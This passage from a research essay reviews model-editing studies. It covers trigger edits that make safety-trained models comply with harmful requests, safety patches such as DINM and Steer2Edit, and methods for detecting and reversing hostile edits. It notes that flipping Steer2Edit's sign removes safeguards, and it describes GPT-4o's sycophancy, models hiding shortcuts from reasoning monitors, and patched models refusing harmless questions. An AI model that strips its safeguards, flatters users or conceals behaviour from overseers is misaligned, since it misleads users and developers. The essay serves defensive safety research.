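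If the model has a 5% chance of returning to its old behaviour in each sentence, a 20-sentence answer avoids this only 36% of the time. A refusal can also be worded in many ways, so making one wording less likely may leave the others available.

*DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety-trained models edited to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present often begin to comply and then return to refusing. However, the paper's measure of this return is unreliable. It is meant to count answers that open with agreement and later include a refusal or an expression of contrast, but the rates were 75% to 96% in unedited models, compared with 31% to 68% after earlier editing methods. Since the unedited models rarely complied, the measure probably includes many ordinary refusals. It therefore can't show how often an edit makes a model begin to comply and then refuse.

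Other evidence suggests that a trained disposition offers limited resistance. Huang, Tan and colleagues' harmful moral edits worked well on assistant models, although the models mostly had to give short choices in those tests. Halloran removed most refusals from several models by changing them directly, without any training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note that existing safeguards have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. A disposition may therefore interrupt a narrow edit tied to one trigger but fail when a change affects the signal that many refusals share.

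False facts can also be unstable, particularly when they contradict much of what the model learned in training. If an edit makes Michael Jordan a baseball player, the model has many chances to mention the Chicago Bulls in a long answer about him. An edit's stability may depend less on whether it opposes a fact or a disposition than on how often the old behaviour has a chance to return.

None of these studies compares the two kinds of edit in the same model, with the same method and answers of the same length. Researchers could do so with a harmless disposition, such as replying in the user's language. They could make one edit that changes a fact and another that makes the model reply in French when a certain word appears, then ask for both one-sentence and page-long answers. If the page-long answers returned to the user's language much more often than they returned to the original fact, that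 would be evidence that dispositions are harder to edit than facts.

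## Edits made as safety patches

A developer can correct a model's bad behaviour with the same editing methods an attacker might use. Suppose an assistant praises every business plan, and a developer edits it to criticise bad ones. If it still tells students that their failing essays are excellent, the edit has changed how it responds to business plans without removing its disposition to flatter.

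Most of the evidence concerns patches that make models refuse harmful requests. In an assistant model, such a patch supports a post-trained disposition to refuse, which clever prompts can get around. If the model has only been pretrained, the patch instead opposes its tendency to continue whatever text it receives.

### Patching a model with one example

In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced DINM, an editing method designed to stop harmful answers. ROME needs a subject's name, which a harmful request may not have. DINM instead works from one harmful request with a safe answer and an unsafe one:

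1. It compares the model's hidden states for the two answers and picks the layer where they differ most.
2. It trains only the second feed-forward matrix in that layer, for a few steps, to make the safe answer more likely.
3. During training, a penalty keeps the model's predictions on an ordinary question close to what they were.
4. When the model is in use, a fixed instruction follows every user's request and tells the model to answer if the request is reasonable.

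Wang and colleagues tested DINM on harmful questions inside attack prompts, which are designed to make a model comply. Across four kinds of input that differed from the edited one, the average share of safe answers rose from 44% to 87% on Llama 2 7B Chat and from 47% to 97% on Mistral 7B, a pretrained model.

The fixed instruction accounts for much of the improvement. The table gives the percentage of safe answers in the hardest test, which combined new questions with new attack prompts.

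| | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 | 49 |
| Instruction only | 55 | 75 |
| Weight edit only | 52 | 61 |
| Both | 78 | 94 |

The instruction alone did better than the weight edit alone on both models, although the combination did best.

Wang and colleagues argue that DINM partly erases the source of harmful answers, while ordinary fine-tuning and preference training only bypass it. They trained a probe to score how toxic a layer's weights were. On Mistral, DINM lowered this score by 2.72% and didn't change the activations entering the edited matrix. The other two methods barely changed the score but shifted those activations.

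DINM freezes everything before the edited matrix, so the same text must produce the same input to that matrix after the edit as it did before. The unchanged activity therefore isn't evidence of erasure. A 2.72% reduction is also weak support for the word "erase", and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is hypothetical.

They also report that DINM made models repeat sentences and refuse some harmless questions. When asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court, edited models usually responded with an apology and a statement that they had no opinions.

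### Answers that only look safe

The repetition seriously undermines the safety scores. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested DINM and a fine-tuning method called FT-M on six models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They found that an edited model might respond to a harmful request with "Car. Car. Car. Car.", which an automatic safety classifier counts as safe. They call this pseudo-detoxification.

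In one test with 50 harmful requests, DINM removed nearly all the unsafe answers, but Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B then produced almost only repetitive text. Only Qwen2 7B showed no noticeable repetition. Stronger edits generally produced fewer unsafe answers but more repetitive ones.

Dong and colleagues therefore counted both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures. Suppose an edited model gives 2 unsafe answers, 45 repetitive ones and 3 proper refusals. A safety classifier would rate 96% of these answers as safe, but only the proper refusals, 6% of the total, are what the developer wanted.

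They then chose the best editing settings for each model and edited it on ten harmful requests, one after another, testing all ten after every edit. Failures fell steadily only in Llama 2 7B. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B became very repetitive, Ministral 8B gave more unsafe answers, and Qwen2 7B got worse after the eighth edit. The test used a single random order, but a developer can't choose the order in which faults are found.

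Dong and colleagues also tested patches in nine languages. DINM worked consistently across them only on Qwen2 7B. Its effect on the other models was much weaker, especially in Bengali and Hindi. Patches made in English mostly failed to protect models in other languages. The exception was again Qwen2 7B, where an English DINM patch reduced unsafe answers in Chinese from 86 out of 100 to 3.

On Qwen2 7B, an FT-M patch made in English left 41 unsafe answers in Chinese, while one made in Chinese left 82. This result suggests that FT-M's effects carry over between languages, although Dong and colleagues, who reported it, see little sign of that.

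Human judges agreed with the safety classifier on at least 95% of answers, but they checked only answers from Qwen2 7B, the model that repeated itself least. The repetition detector catches only extreme cases, so other kinds of nonsense could still be classified as safe.

### Editing the components behind refusal

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start from a refusal direction instead of a single request. Steering adds such a direction to the hidden states while the model runs, whereas Steer2Edit turns it into permanent changes to individual attention heads and feed-forward neurons:

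1. For each layer's attention part and feed-forward part, average the output over refusals and over compliant answers. The difference between the two averages is the direction v.
2. For each head or neuron, calculate g, the cosine between v and the component's average output. A positive g means that the component tends to push towards refusal.
3. Set the strength of the edit to λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)), where ρ and α control how large and how selective the edits are.
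4. Add λv̂k̂ᵀ to the component's weights W, where v̂ and k̂ are v and Wᵀv scaled to length 1.

For example, with ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, components with g between −0.16 and 0.16 stay unchanged. A head with g = 0.20 gets a strength of 1, and one with g = −0.20 gets a strength of −1.

Before the edit, a component contributes v̂ᵀWh along the refusal direction for an input h. The edit multiplies this contribution by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖, which strengthens or weakens the component's existing refusal signal. Unlike ROME's edits, it isn't tied to the key of one phrase.

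The table gives percentages for Llama 2 7B Chat. The harmful requests came with two kinds of automated attack. The harmless requests are borderline cases that safety-trained models often refuse, so even the original model refused most of them. The task score is the average score on tests of mathematics, programming and common sense.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Task score |
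|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.9 | 60.1 | 35.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 50.3 | – | 35.0 |
| Steering while the model runs | 60.5 | 65.8 | – |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2 | 66.4 | 28.0 |

The steering row shows the setting with nearly the same rate of unnecessary refusals as Steer2Edit. At that rate, the model edited with Steer2Edit refused many more harmful requests than the steered model, so the edit did more than make the model refuse everything. But the edited model also lost about a fifth of its task score.

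The drop in task score varied widely between models. On Llama 2 70B Chat, refusals of harmful requests rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but the task score fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. The mathematics score alone fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which handles images and text, refusals rose from 73.9% to 98.2%, but the task score fell by less than a point.

AlphaEdit had almost no effect. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the method protecting existing behaviour and editing only one layer. Editing one layer can't be the whole reason, since DINM does the same and changed behaviour a great deal. Their version of AlphaEdit also copied its target values from the model's activity during refusals, instead of searching for values that produce the desired answer, as the usual method does.

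Sun and colleagues' best safety edits were mostly to a small number of attention heads, but in Zong and colleagues' transplants, feed-forward weights restored far more refusals than attention weights did. Both results can be true, because the best place to edit a behaviour need not be where training changed it most. Sun and colleagues don't report a comparison with randomly chosen heads. In Wang and Veitch's study of truthfulness, random heads sometimes worked as well as carefully chosen ones.

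Reversing the sign of every λ in Steer2Edit would make the model refuse less. Sun and colleagues warn that people could use the method to remove safeguards and share the edited model without disclosing the change.

### Finding and undoing someone else's edit

A company that downloads a model may want to know whether anyone has edited it. Earlier detection methods needed a list of facts that someone might have changed. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to identify and remove factual edits using only the edited model's weights.

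To trace edits, researchers trained a model to identify the new answer that an edit had inserted, such as "Glasgow", from the edited matrix. They put each of 600 edited matrices into the model in turn, gave it the same five meaningless tokens each time, and trained other weights in the model until it produced the inserted answer. They then tested it on edits it hadn't seen.

One way to reverse a ROME edit is to split the edited matrix into rank-one parts with singular value decomposition and remove the largest ones. This can work because ROME's edits are often strong enough to dominate those parts. In GPT-2 XL, removing the single largest part restored the original answer in 87% of cases.

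The table gives the percentage of edits traced and reversed. The reversal figures are for whichever number of removed parts worked best.

| Method and model | New answer identified | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99 | 95 |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 96 | 80 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 91 | 63 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91 | 55 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 2 | 81 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 3 | 64 |

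AlphaEdit's changes were almost impossible to trace. Reversing them in Llama 3 also meant removing 2,162 components from each edited matrix, more than half of the maximum of 4,096. Youssef and colleagues found that reversing edits didn't harm Llama 3's general abilities, but they tested this on ROME edits and removed only 15 components.

Tracing would also be harder in practice than in the experiment. Youssef and colleagues made their 600 training examples by editing the original model. A company that had the original could instead subtract the original's weights from the suspect model's, while one without it would have to make training examples from a model that may already contain a hostile edit.

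Reversal can undo good edits as well as bad ones. If a developer had corrected a dangerous medical error with ROME, a company that removed the largest parts as a precaution might bring the error back. These experiments tested only factual edits, so they don't show whether the same procedure would remove a DINM or Steer2Edit patch.

Language models can also inspect weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's Astra had to find a poisoned small language model by reading its weights, without running any code. It succeeded in all ten runs when the poisoning happened during the original training, but in only seven when it came from later fine-tuning, which made small changes across all the weights. In the fine-tuned case, Astra mostly concluded that someone had trained the model to stop early, so it could flag the poisoned model without understanding what was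 wrong with it.

Publishing a patch may expose the data it was meant to remove. Anyone with both versions of a model can calculate the weight change, and in a ROME edit the rows of that change depend directly on the subject's key. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) reports that attackers can recover such data from weight changes. The paper proposes disguising the subject's traces in the update and suggests that regulators and platforms consider requiring auditable edits. These aims may conflict, because a disguise that protects private data could also hide a hostile edit from an auditor.

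### Can editing align a model?

Editing is appealing as an alignment tool because it could correct a fault directly, without the cost and side effects of retraining. The post *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* describes two ambitious versions. In one, researchers would find the part of a model that represents its goal and redirect that part to a better goal. In the other, automated systems would search for faulty parts of a model and patch them.

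Besides objecting that a model may keep a dangerous goal after losing dangerous facts, the post argues that the facts are hard to remove completely. To remove everything a model knows about poisonous mushrooms, someone would have to list every species, common name, habitat and region, and one missed association could reveal the rest.

Steer2Edit avoids this difficulty because it doesn't need a list of facts. It changes how readily a model refuses across many different requests. But refusal isn't a goal either. A model that refuses to help a poisoner might still give reckless advice to someone who innocently asks about picking mushrooms, because the question contains nothing to refuse.

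The post also suggests that an advanced model might notice an edit that contradicts its other knowledge and try to undo it. The editing experiments provide no evidence that models intend to undo edits, but they do show that an edit can fail without any such intention. For example, Xie and colleagues found that attention heads in later layers brought back old answers.

Other methods don't clearly solve the problem. Huang, Tan and colleagues' benevolent edits worked in the edited scenarios, but this doesn't show that the model's priorities changed. Training on documents can produce broader beliefs than local edits, yet training on Jose and Stastny's documents about reward hacking didn't stop later misbehaviour. The evidence supports using edits to reduce a particular, measurable failure for a while, but not assuming that a patched model now has good goals.

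### How developers have corrected their models

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of correcting a deployed model. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first changed the system prompt late on the Sunday after the release to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it also planned to change its training techniques and system prompts.

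Neither account mentions a narrow weight edit, but both come from one developer, and others may use such edits without disclosing it. A developer that restores an earlier version already knows how that version behaves with millions of users. But restoring it also removes any improvements in the update, and can't correct a fault that every earlier version shares.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI thinks several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A series of safety patches could likewise pass separate tests and interact badly.

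Tests can also mislead a developer if they rely on what a model writes about its own behaviour. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model might mention fewer shortcuts but take just as many. A developer who checked only the written reasoning would then think the penalty had worked. A weight edit could mislead its developer in the same way if it changed what the model reports about its behaviour more than the behaviour itself.

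### Tests for a patch

Suppose a developer has patched the assistant that praised every business plan. Before relying on the patch, the developer should set pass marks and then run the following tests:

1. Look for the same disposition elsewhere. Ask the model to judge essays, computer code and risky personal decisions, in several languages and in long conversations. If it still flatters users there, the patch has only hidden one sign of the problem.
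2. Show it good plans as well. A model that now criticises everything is no more honest than before.
3. Have people read a sample of the answers, and count repetition, nonsense and needless refusals as failures.
4. Compare the patch with a simple instruction in the prompt and with a random weight change of the same size. If the instruction works as well, there is little reason to edit the weights.
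5. Check actions as well as words. For example, let the model divide an imaginary budget between several plans. If it criticises a bad plan but still funds it generously, its judgment may not have changed.
6. Put the model under pressure by having users insist that their plans are brilliant, or by starting the conversation with examples of the old flattery.
7. Repeat all the tests after adding other patches and after any further training, since fine-tuning brought back much of the unsafe content that edits had removed from image models.

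A small test set can also miss rare failures. A patched model that passes all 100 independent tests could still fail about 3% of the time, because a model with that failure rate has roughly a 5% chance of passing them all. At that rate, an assistant that gives feedback on a million plans a day could flatter 30,000 users. The developer should therefore keep checking real conversations after release and have the unpatched version ready in case the patch does more harm than the original fault.
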